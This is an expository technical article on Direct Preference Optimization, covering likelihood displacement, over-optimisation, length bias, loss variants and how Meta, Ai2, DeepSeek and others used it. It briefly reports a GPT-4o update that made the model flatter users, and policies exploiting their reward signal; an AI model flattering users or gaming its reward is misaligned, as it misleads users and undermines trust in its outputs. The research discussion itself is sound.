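When the stored answers lose probability, other answers must gain it, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. The stored answers free up almost no probability, since a log-probability of −40 is a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. But answers share the network's parameters, so an update that lowers the probability of one refusal tends to lower that of many similarly worded refusals, which together may hold most of the probability for a prompt.

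Razin and colleagues also studied the effect with one-word answers. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to say whether it would make a given statement, then ran DPO on one prompt with "No" as the chosen answer and "Never" as the rejected one. In the largest drop, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01. After five updates, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average. By the 25th update, most of that gain had moved to lowercase "no", so the reversal of meaning was temporary in this model.

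The last layer of a language model explains how a word with the opposite meaning can gain. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector, and each word in the vocabulary has a vector of its own. The inner product of the two is the word's score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. For a one-word answer, DPO pushes the hidden vector in the direction

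$$W_c - W_r$$

which is the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. Any word whose vector points in this direction gains.

Suppose the vectors are (1, 1) for "No", (1, −1) for "Never" and (−1, 2) for "Yes". These numbers are made up, but the first entry could represent disagreement. "No" and "Never" have the same first entry, so it cancels when we subtract one vector from the other, leaving (0, 2). Adding half of that difference to the hidden vector raises the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Yes" by 2, and lowers that of "Never" by 1. If the probabilities of "No", "Never" and "Yes" started at 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, they end at 0.42, 0.01 and 0.57. The model now prefers "No" to "Never" much more strongly and the loss is lower, but the most likely answer has become "Yes". In Gemma-2B, a real model, the difference between "No" and "Never" is almost at right angles to the "No" vector, with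 a length of 0.16 along that vector and 3.14 perpendicular to it.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden vectors at every position and compute a similarity score for the pair:

$$\text{CHES} = s_c\cdot s_r - \lVert s_c\rVert^2$$

Here $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the sums for the chosen and rejected answers, and CHES is short for centered hidden embedding similarity. They trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different CHES scores. The higher the score, the more the chosen answers' log-probability fell, but with the lowest scores it rose. The edit distance between the two answers did not predict the fall.

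This complicates the case for training on a model's own answers. Two samples from one model are often nearly the same, and here that similarity caused the damage. Razin and colleagues also trained on pairs of human-labelled answers from a variety of models, each pairing a refusal with a compliant answer, and the refusals did not weaken. This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' finding that DPO's safety rate rose sharply when they discarded pairs whose answers were both safe or both unsafe.

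The size of the drop probably depends on the training settings. For each dataset, Razin and colleagues picked the largest learning rate that still lowered the loss. For the models' own answers this was 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times Zephyr's rate, so a lower rate might have done less harm. For the human-labelled pairs it was 10⁻⁶, so the comparison between the two datasets is somewhat unequal.

Nor is a falling probability harmful in itself. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that teams often run SFT on the chosen answers first, so that these are roughly what the reference model would write. The average log-ratio on such answers is then about

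$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so this average has to fall whenever the policy changes at all. In the experiments, win rates improved at first as the average fell and got worse only later.

The effect on the model depends on which answers gain probability. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes probability collecting on outputs the model was already confident in. For an ordinary chat question, those outputs may be good. In mathematics, this shift is more likely to do harm because few answers are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four studies in which DPO tended to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

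### A counterexample that needs a zero

Xu and colleagues tried to prove that DPO has a fault PPO doesn't share. In their counterexample the reference model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the only preference pair ranks the first above the second. If the policy gives these two answers probabilities $a$ and $b$, the loss is

$$\log\!\big(1+(b/a)^{\beta}\big)$$

The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever $b$, the probability of the rejected answer, is zero. This holds even if $a$, the probability of the preferred answer, is only 0.1 and the remaining 0.9 goes to a third answer that the reference model never gives. PPO can't end up with this policy, because its KL penalty would be infinite.

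The proof depends on that zero, but a language model never produces one. Softmax divides each word's exponential by the sum of all of them, and an exponential is always positive. If the third answer instead has a reference probability of 0.001, DPO can still reach 0.9, but so can RLHF if the reward model overrates that answer. With β at 0.1, a score 0.84 higher than the first answer's is enough. Once every answer has some reference probability, the strict separation between the two methods disappears, because any policy that also gives every answer some probability is the RLHF optimum for its own implicit reward, which fits the labels equally well.

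The DPO loss still places no limit on the probability of an answer missing from the pairs, though this is a weaker point. Xu and colleagues also ran a toy test with eight prompts and eight possible answers, using a network that did have a softmax. DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the preference pairs from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also overrated some of the missing answers, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them. The drift can therefore occur in a realistic kind of network, though it was far smaller here than in the counterexample.

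### When the policy can't express the reward

Statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. In the three-answer example by Gopalan and colleagues, the answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to

$$e^{\theta},\quad e^{-\theta},\quad 1$$

At the start θ is zero and all three answers are equally likely. The policy can't make A more likely without making B less likely, and vice versa.

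Suppose almost all the preference pairs compare A with C. People usually prefer A, so DPO raises θ, which makes the model less likely to give B, the best answer. With β = 2, the results are as follows.

| Training | A (reward 2) | B (reward 3) | C (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, pairs of A and C | 51% | 19% | 31% | 1.88 |
| DPO, pairs of A and B | 25% | 42% | 33% | 2.09 |
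| RLHF with the true rewards | 23% | 45% | 32% | 2.13 |

More data of the same kind would not help, because the policy in the second row already fits the A–C labels perfectly. The outcome depends on which answers were chosen for comparison. This problem also differs from likelihood displacement, because the chosen answer gains probability and the answer that loses probability hardly appears in the pairs.

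A network with billions of parameters is much more flexible than a seesaw, but the problem is still worth taking seriously because, as Shi and colleagues argue, a DPO policy has to learn a harder function than a reward model does. A reward model needs only one score for a finished answer. A DPO policy has to express the same judgment through its next-token probabilities, so at every point in the text these must reflect how good the possible continuations are.

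Shi and colleagues tested the theory on GPT-2-large. RLHF beat online DPO when they froze the first half of the policy's layers and supplied exact rewards, but DPO did better when they weakened the reward model instead. They also prove that DPO can fail even with fresh samples when the policy is too limited.

### Too much training

Over-optimisation occurs when a policy exploits its reward model and its answers get worse. DPO has no separate reward model, but Rafailov and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β, and GPT-4 judged the results. As the policies moved away from the reference model, win rates rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, the best result came after training on 25% of the data. The smallest model began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the largest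 held up better.

A formula from earlier work on reward models fits the curve well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

$R$ is the quality of the answers, which the researchers measured by win rate; $d$ is the distance from the reference model; and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Quality peaks where $\log d = a/b - 1$. A parabola in $d$ fits about as well, so the exact form matters little.

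Neither the DPO loss nor the share of pairs ranked correctly had much relation to the win rate, which is the more troubling result for a team deciding when to stop training. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with larger models. They trained on UltraFeedback, starting from SFT models that included two from the Zephyr project. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply, and the version with the lowest held-out loss was not the best one. Training for three epochs did improve Zephyr's scores, so a team has to test the model's answers to find the point where more training starts to make them worse.

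### Longer answers

Length is the easiest symptom to measure. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that the chosen answers in Anthropic's dialogue data averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In the Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. People's preference for length was therefore slight, but DPO models trained on these data wrote answers about twice as long on average. Smaller values of β gave longer answers. DPO exaggerated a small difference, much as it did with bold headings in the experiment by Geng and colleagues.

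Park and colleagues dealt with this by adding a length term to the margin inside the loss:

$$\beta\,\Delta_\theta(y_c)-\beta\,\Delta_\theta(y_r)+\alpha\big(|y_c|-|y_r|\big)$$

The bars denote length in tokens, and α sets the strength of the length adjustment. Suppose a pair has a margin of 0.8 and α is 0.01. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, the margin becomes 1.3 and the pair's weight in training falls from 0.31 to 0.21. If it is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.43. The model therefore learns less from pairs where the chosen answer could have been preferred for its length.

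Among models with similar answer lengths, this correction raised win rates by up to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries, although GPT-4 as a judge favours long answers. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) later introduced a method that shortened answers by 10% to 40% while improving performance. But DPO can exaggerate features other than length, and when Rafailov and colleagues applied the length term, over-optimisation remained and may have got worse.

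### What the repairs repair

IPO, which trains towards a fixed gap between the two log-ratios, reduced over-optimisation in Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 experiments, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or none. But IPO's loss still depends only on that gap, which is 8 for both policies in the arithmetic example. It therefore can't prevent likelihood displacement, as Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment confirms.

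| Training | Change in chosen answers' log-probability, Gemma | Same, Llama | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell |
| IPO | −73.4 | −65.9 | fell |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| DPO on the least similar 5% of pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose more than with the SFT term |

The SFT term addresses displacement directly by adding a charge for making the chosen answer unlikely:

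$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)$$

With λ at 0.1, which Razin and colleagues used for Llama, policy A's loss becomes 4.17 and policy B's 4.67, so training now favours A. The term stopped the models' refusal rate from falling, but filtering the data worked better, even though the chosen answers still became less likely. A team that tracked only the log-probabilities of the chosen answers would therefore have picked the less effective remedy.

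*SimPO* (2024) drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token as the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

SimPO also subtracts a target margin, γ, from the difference between the two rewards. A long answer no longer earns a larger reward just by having more tokens. As *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) explains, a higher reward also means a higher per-token likelihood when the model writes, which is often untrue of DPO. But SimPO doesn't rule out displacement either. If both answers in the arithmetic example have 20 tokens, the difference per token is 0.3 under both policy A and policy B.

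Both the SFT term and the length average had precedents. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, SLiC-HF already had an SFT-like term in 2023, and RRHF divided log-probabilities by length.

PEPO, a 2026 method by Barla and colleagues, comes with a proof that it avoids over-optimisation. It splits the preference pairs into two or three parts, trains a small add-on to the model on each part, and generates text by favouring answers on which the resulting models agree. In simplified form, each answer gets the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to it, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. One model's mistake therefore has little effect unless the others share it. For example, if one model gives a strange answer 0.6 and a sensible one 0.4, and another gives them 0.05 and 0.95, the lowest values are 0.05 and 0.4, which become 11% and 89%.

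The proof that PEPO can compete with a policy that always gives one particular answer requires enough examples of that answer in the data. DPO's guarantee requires good coverage even of answers that no sensible policy would give. Earlier variants had similar proofs, but they required knowing the distribution that produced the stored answers, which is unknown for UltraFeedback's mixture of models.

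In practice, PEPO's win rate against the starting model levelled off with further training instead of dropping. At their best epochs on Llama 3.1 8B, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons, an earlier variant called χ²PO won 70.7%, and DPO with an SFT term won 69.7%. The theory is further from practice than these scores suggest, because it assumes a finite table of prompts and answers and requires data that grows with the square of the number of possible answers, which is astronomical for language. PEPO also needs several models to generate each answer and doesn't produce a single model that a later stage of training could start from.

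### Changing the loss or changing the data

Researchers who propose a variant usually find that it beats DPO. In Li's comparison, however, changing the loss brought no significant gain, whereas Ivison and colleagues had shown how much the choice of data matters.

Gopalan and colleagues varied both in one experiment. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with four losses, first on UltraFeedback and then on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and tested the model on other questions from that exam. The losses included DPOP, which penalises a fall in the chosen answer's probability, and their own variant, AuxDPO, which gives each stored answer an extra adjustable number to absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't express.

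| Loss | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

Switching from DPO to AuxDPO added 12 points with the general data, UltraFeedback, and five with the exam questions. Switching from UltraFeedback to the exam questions added almost 20 points to plain DPO, which then beat every variant trained on UltraFeedback. Training on exam questions is an unusually direct way to improve an exam score, so the gap would be smaller for a general assistant.

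The refusal experiment is an even more extreme case. The best filter kept about 18 of the 370 pairs, and training on those with the plain DPO loss made the models refuse more often, as Razin and colleagues had intended. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but when more were kept, refusals fell again.

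## Llama 3: DPO inside a large laboratory's pipeline

Meta changed both the loss and the data when it used DPO on Llama 3.1, a family of downloadable models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, released in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the training. The models are now several generations old, but the recipe still shows how a company that could easily have afforded PPO designed a pipeline around DPO.

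In April 2024, Meta released the first two Llama 3 chat models, which it had trained with SFT, rejection sampling, PPO and DPO (Meta, 2024). Lambert noted in Interconnects' *Llama 3* that DPO was the only one of these methods that Meta had not used for Llama 2, and he credited most of the improvement to cleaner data. Three months later, Meta's training recipe no longer included PPO.

### One round of training

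Meta repeated the same cycle six times. In each round, annotators held conversations with several of Meta's latest models and compared answers from two of them at every turn. They rated the better answer as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. They could then improve it by rewriting it or telling the model what to fix, so some prompts had three ranked answers. Meta trained only on pairs rated "significantly better" or "better". About 82% of the comparisons were general English, and the rest covered code, other languages, and reasoning with tools. As the models improved, Meta asked for harder prompts.

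Next, Meta trains a reward model on all the preference data collected so far and uses it mainly for rejection sampling. For each of the annotators' prompts, the best current model typically writes 10 to 30 answers, and Meta keeps the one the reward model scores highest. By that score, the best of 10 answers beats, on average, about 91% of what the model would write, and the best of 30 about 97%. The best-of-128 test in the DPO paper worked the same way, but Meta generates the extra answers during training, so users don't have to wait for the model to write 30 answers.

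The winning answers go into the SFT data, along with a lot of other model-written text and a little human-curated text. SFT starts from the pretrained model, so each round seems to pass on its gains mainly through the data it produces.

Generating good data took a lot of checking, especially for code. Training the 405B model on its own solutions did not help and could make it worse. Meta therefore had the model write tests for its solutions, ran the tests, and asked it to revise whatever failed. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after revision. Only dialogues that passed every check went into SFT, so the model learned from test results without reinforcement learning.

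DPO then trains the SFT model, mostly on the newest preference pairs. The best models from earlier rounds generated the answers that annotators ranked, so the answers resemble the current model's outputs. The experiments on fresh answers had shown that this resemblance is important. The pairs are not strictly on-policy, because the two answers in each pair came from different models and the annotators had finished before DPO began.

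Meta also trains several versions each of the reward model, the SFT model and the DPO model, using different data or settings, and averages the parameters of each model's versions. The best resulting models help write the answers for the next round.

| | Zephyr-7B-β | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the answers in the pairs | a mixture of other models | Meta's own recent models |
| Who compared them | GPT-4 | human annotators |
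| Reward model | none | yes, to select answers for SFT |
| Rounds | 1 | 6 |
| DPO learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ |
| β | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Changes to the DPO loss | none | two |

The learning rate is surprisingly high. It is 20 times Zephyr's and slightly above the 9 × 10⁻⁶ that Lambert had considered too high in Nvidia's experiment. Meta also used the same rate for SFT, whereas Zephyr's team had used a much lower rate for DPO than for SFT. This suggests that particular set-ups required a very low rate, but that DPO in general does not. It doesn't show that Zephyr could have used Meta's rate, because Meta does not give the batch size and its changes to the loss may have made larger steps safer.

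### Two changes to the loss

Meta's first change was to leave formatting tokens, which mark who is speaking and where an answer ends, out of the DPO loss. When these tokens were included, the model sometimes repeated itself at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. Meta hypothesizes that this happens because DPO makes tokens more likely in the preferred answer and less likely in the rejected one, which creates a conflict for tokens that appear in both.

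Suppose the reference model gives the end marker a probability of 90% after both the chosen and the rejected answer. If the policy lowers this to 0.6% after the rejected answer and changes nothing else, that answer's log-probability falls by about 5. With β at 0.1, the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.474, even though the policy has only learned not to stop after the rejected answer, and nothing about which answer has better content. This habit could easily spread to other answers. Leaving the marker out of both sums prevents the policy from reducing the loss this way.

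Second, Meta added an SFT term on the chosen answers, with a weight of 0.2, to preserve the format of the answers and keep the chosen ones from becoming less likely. Razin and colleagues studied this drop in likelihood in their refusal experiment.

Meta also came close to Razin and colleagues' other remedy, choosing pairs whose answers differ more. For safety training, it found that DPO worked particularly well when the two answers were "nearly orthogonal in an embedding space", meaning that the vectors representing them were almost at right angles, a sign that the texts had little in common. Meta gives no figures for this effect, but it agrees with their finding that pairs of very similar answers caused the damage.

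### Why Meta preferred DPO to PPO

Meta says that DPO needed less compute than PPO for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as using a certain word three times. Meta also describes reinforcement-learning algorithms in general as less stable and harder to scale.

The point about compute is easy to believe because, at this size, PPO's usual four models would take up 3.2 terabytes and DPO's two would take up half that. PPO can use a smaller reward model, which would narrow the gap. Meta still had to generate up to 30 answers per prompt for rejection sampling, but it could do this in bulk before training. Better memory management alone more than doubled the speed of rejection sampling.

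The claim about performance is harder to assess because Meta published no scores for the comparison. PPO usually outperformed DPO in the controlled experiments of 2024. In Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, Lambert reports hearing in many off-the-record conversations that PPO could beat DPO by well over 5% on average, though nobody told him on which tests. Meta's DPO had an advantage over the DPO in most of the controlled experiments because its preference pairs came from recent versions of Meta's own models. It is also unclear how much effort Meta put into tuning PPO.

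### How the 405B model compared

Meta asked annotators to compare the 405B model with three closed models on about 7,000 prompts, most of them hard. The teams that trained the model had no access to these prompts. The 405B model did about as well overall as the January 2024 version of GPT-4, but better in long conversations about code and reasoning and worse in Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese. It matched GPT-4o on English prompts. Annotators preferred it to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in English but not in coding and reasoning. Meta warns that tone, structure and length strongly affected the annotators' judgments.

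The benchmark scores, which depend less on style, give a similar picture.

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 (January 2024) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 88.6 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 88.0 |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 89.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 73.8 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 51.1 | 41.4 | 53.6 | 59.4 |

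A pipeline that used DPO instead of PPO could therefore produce a model comparable to the best closed models of mid-2024, including in mathematics and code, where Zephyr and Tülu 2 had fallen well short of ChatGPT. DPO may not explain this performance, because Meta had pretrained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens, with almost 50 times the compute used for the largest Llama 2, and its report does not separate DPO's contribution from that of the other stages.

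### What DPO removed and what it left

By using DPO, Meta avoided the most delicate parts of PPO: the value function, text generation during training, and settings such as advantage normalisation.

But Meta kept fresh samples from its own models, a reward model and human annotators, all of which Zephyr had done without. Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* reports more than 10 million human-annotated samples for the April models, compared with UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts.

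Much of the remaining know-how concerned data. Early batches contained too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies, which Meta had to filter or rebalance. When it kept only the code answers that an earlier Llama model had rated perfect in correctness and style, benchmark scores fell, because the filter had mostly removed the hard problems. Meta then revised answers to the hardest problems until they passed. Its reward model and its Llama-based grader often rated different examples as good, and combining them worked best. A team that had only the formula for the DPO loss would have to discover all this for itself.

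According to Lambert's *RLHF roundup*, Ai2 had the same Llama 3 base models as Meta and working code for both DPO and PPO, but its chat models, especially those with 70 billion parameters, were still much weaker than Meta's. The comparison is with the April models, for which Meta had also used PPO, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Lambert also blamed the poor state of open software for training large models. Still, Ai2 had the base models and both algorithms, so the gap must have come from something else.

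The Chinese company Alibaba also kept a reward model alongside DPO. According to its *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), it first ran DPO on stored preference pairs. It then had the current model write several answers to each prompt, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and ran DPO on those pairs.

### DPO as a service for customers

Closed developers disclose much less. In November 2023, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that he knew of no commercial API model trained with DPO, and that at least one company had tried it and decided against it. (Customers use an API model over the internet without getting the weights.) The following month, he wrote there that many conversations had convinced him that the leading laboratories trained the reward model and the policy separately.

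Amazon later became a clear exception. In *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), it reports training its commercial Nova models with SFT, fitting a reward model to human preferences, and then using "methods like" DPO and PPO. It does not say how much each method contributed or whether every Nova model was trained with both.

OpenAI began offering DPO to its customers in December 2024. Its Preference Fine-Tuning service, launched with GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024), trains a model on pairs the customer supplies and costs the same per token as SFT. One early user, Rogo, was building an assistant that breaks financial analysts' complex questions into smaller ones. After SFT, the assistant could miss relevant measures, such as annual recurring revenue when someone asked how fast a company was growing. DPO fixed this, and accuracy on Rogo's own benchmark rose from 75% for the base model to over 80%.

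OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) recommends DPO for tone, politeness and other matters of taste, but not for teaching a model entirely new tasks. It suggests reinforcement learning for tasks with measurable results. The guide calls a β of about 1 a sensible starting point, but its example, which teaches a customer-service assistant to be more cheerful, uses 0.1, as Zephyr and Llama 3 did.

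OpenAI is winding down its whole fine-tuning platform, so the closure is weak evidence about DPO in particular. According to OpenAI, new customers can no longer use the platform, and eligible existing customers can start training jobs only until 6 January 2027.

Google has a similar service, which it extended to two models in *Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI*. The example code in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* now uses Gemini 3.5 Flash. Like OpenAI, Google recommends running SFT on the preferred answers first, and Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* suggests one or two epochs.

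### What closed developers say about their own models

OpenAI and Google sell DPO to customers, but that doesn't tell us how they trained the underlying models. OpenAI briefly described its process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), after it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users. After SFT, the model writes answers to prompts, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is online reinforcement learning, though OpenAI does not name the algorithm.

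The incident also shows that reward signals were still hard to get right. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

More recent documents add little. In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that it uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to reason. In its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI mentions improvements to how it grades answers during reinforcement learning. Neither statement rules out DPO at another stage.

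Google's descriptions are similar. *Gemini* (2023) reports that the first Gemini models went through SFT, then reward-model training, then RLHF. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google spent more compute on reinforcement learning and relied more on answers that a program can verify and on models that act as judges. The term RLHF does not rule out DPO, since Alibaba uses that term as the heading for a stage that consists of DPO. *Gemini 2.5* mentions changes to the reinforcement-learning algorithm but does not name the algorithm.

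Anthropic used reinforcement learning for its early assistants, but its account of a recent model is even less specific. It says that Claude Opus 4.7 went through "substantial post-training" to make it a helpful assistant that follows the values in its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. That could describe DPO, reinforcement learning or both. These disclosures don't show whether OpenAI, Google or Anthropic has ever used DPO on its flagship models.

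## Tülu 3 and Olmo 3: DPO as a step before reinforcement learning

Unlike closed laboratories, Ai2 publishes its training data, its code and a copy of each model after every training stage. Its Tülu 3 (November 2024) and Olmo 3 (November 2025) model families went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), so anyone can see how the scores changed at each stage. Both families are now well behind the best models, so the scores are useful here only for comparing the stages.

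### Tülu 3's preference pairs

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) started from the Llama 3.1 base models, which Meta had also used for its own chat models. After SFT on about 939,000 prompts, they made preference pairs with an updated version of the UltraFeedback method, using newer models to write the answers and GPT-4o to grade them.

Unlike UltraFeedback, the data included some answers from the model that DPO would train. In about 19,000 of the 271,000 pairs for the eight-billion-parameter model, one answer came from that model and the other from a different model. Adding such pairs improved the results, which is consistent with the experiments on fresh answers.

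Another 20,000 or so pairs trained the model to follow exact instructions. GPT-4o rewrote each prompt to relax one condition, and the answer to the easier prompt became the rejected one. If a prompt asked for a packing list with five items, all in lower case, GPT-4o might drop the lower-case requirement. The two answers differed mainly in whether they met the relaxed condition. These pairs raised scores on IFEval, which tests this skill. Similar sets for mathematics and code did not help with either subject.

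By this time, using a judge from OpenAI made little difference. Lambert and colleagues had five models label the same 10,000 prompts and trained on each set of labels. The average scores ranged from 56.6 to 57.3, and Meta's downloadable Llama 3.1 405B came within 0.1 points of GPT-4o. They chose GPT-4o because it was cheap and convenient.

Zephyr's recipe, on the other hand, had stopped working. With Zephyr's settings and the UltraFeedback data, DPO lowered the average of an early Tülu 3 SFT model from 55.7 to 55.2. PPO reached 55.5 at best and SimPO 52.9. Only length-normalised DPO beat the SFT model, with 57.3. It divides each answer's log-ratio by the answer's length in tokens, so the margin inside the loss becomes

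$$\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\,\Delta_\theta(y_c)-\frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\,\Delta_\theta(y_r)$$

The team set β to 5. Because of the division by length, this holds the model to the reference model much less tightly than a β of 5 would in ordinary DPO. The effect is the same as an ordinary β of 0.1 for a 50-token answer and 0.01 for a 500-token answer.

The comparison was uneven, because the team tried six settings of length-normalised DPO, two each of PPO and SimPO, and only one of ordinary DPO. The settings also mattered a great deal. Training for three epochs instead of one lowered the winning score from 57.3 to 53.4.

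The team later ran a fuller comparison with PPO on the same prompts. PPO's average was slightly lower than DPO's, but the team had trained the reward model only once and not tuned it, so PPO could probably have done better. A PPO run took 28 hours on two machines, while a DPO run took four hours on one. Because of this 14-fold difference in machine time, the team decided to use DPO for preferences and keep PPO for RLVR.

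### What each stage added to Tülu 3

RLVR keeps the objective of RLHF, including the KL penalty, but a program supplies the reward:

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}10 & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For Tülu 3, the prompts were about 30,000 school mathematics questions, competition problems and instructions with checkable conditions. The team still used a reward model to initialize the value function, but adding that model's scores to the reward made the results noisier and worse.

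Each cell in the table gives the score after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR.

| Test | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, length-controlled) | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 → 56.1 → 55.0 | 55.7 → 67.9 → 67.6 | – |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 | 82.4 → 85.0 → 86.0 |
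| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 → 84.3 → 87.6 | 91.1 → 93.5 → 93.5 | 93.6 → 94.2 → 95.5 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 86.2 → 83.9 → 83.9 | 92.9 → 92.4 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.2 → 95.9 |
| MMLU (factual knowledge) | 65.9 → 68.7 → 68.2 | 78.9 → 83.3 → 83.1 | 84.4 → 86.6 → 87.0 |
| Safety | 93.1 → 87.2 → 85.5 | 94.4 → 89.0 → 88.3 | 87.7 → 85.5 → 86.7 |
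| Average of all tests | 60.6 → 64.7 → 65.1 | 72.6 → 76.2 → 76.2 | 77.5 → 79.6 → 80.7 |

DPO produced most of the improvement after SFT, adding between two and four points to the average, while RLVR added about one point at most. The biggest gain was in chat, where DPO raised AlpacaEval by about 20 points at every model size. DPO also raised MATH by roughly nine or ten points in the two smaller models, whereas Zephyr's and Tülu 2's DPO data had done little for mathematics. However, it lowered safety scores at every size.

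RLVR mainly improved performance on the tasks used in its training. The small model gained 3.3 points on GSM8K, and the largest gained 7.4 on MATH, more than it had lost on that test during DPO. Some runs of the small model reached 89.4 on GSM8K, but the team did not choose them because they did worse on other tests.

These models narrowed the gap between Ai2's chat models and Meta's. Earlier in 2024, Ai2's had been much weaker, even on the same Llama 3 base. Tülu 3 70B averaged 76.2, compared with 74.1 for Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 70B. That lead comes entirely from AlpacaEval and safety, and on the other ten tests Meta's model averages about 0.3 points more. Ai2 also chose its data with these tests in view. It is fairer to call the two models level, which is still a good result for Ai2, since it bought its preference labels from GPT-4o while Meta had paid for several rounds of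 human comparisons.

The 405-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 averaged 80.7, and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o averaged 81.6. But GPT-4o was well ahead in chat, scoring 65.0 on AlpacaEval to Tülu 3's 51.4.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) then applied the recipe to Ai2's own base models, whose pretraining data is also public.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the group average

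In Tülu 3, reinforcement learning was a small final adjustment. It became the main focus of attention with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, reasoning models that write out a long chain of working before they answer. Both improved greatly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, published the order of its training stages. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, the company first trained a model called R1-Zero without SFT. The only rewards came from rules that checked the answer, ran the code or checked the format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero learned to reason, but its output mixed languages and was hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek therefore began with SFT on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and then ran reinforcement learning. It selected good answers from the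 resulting model, ran SFT again on about 800,000 examples, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning.

That last round also covered helpfulness and harmlessness, and a neural network scored the answers. Zephyr's team would have used DPO here, but no step in the sequence is DPO.

The algorithm was GRPO. In place of PPO's value function, it samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expected one. An answer's advantage is its own reward minus that average:

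$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

where $G$ is the number of answers in the group. Suppose a model answers a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, so training makes the two correct answers more likely and the six wrong ones slightly less likely.

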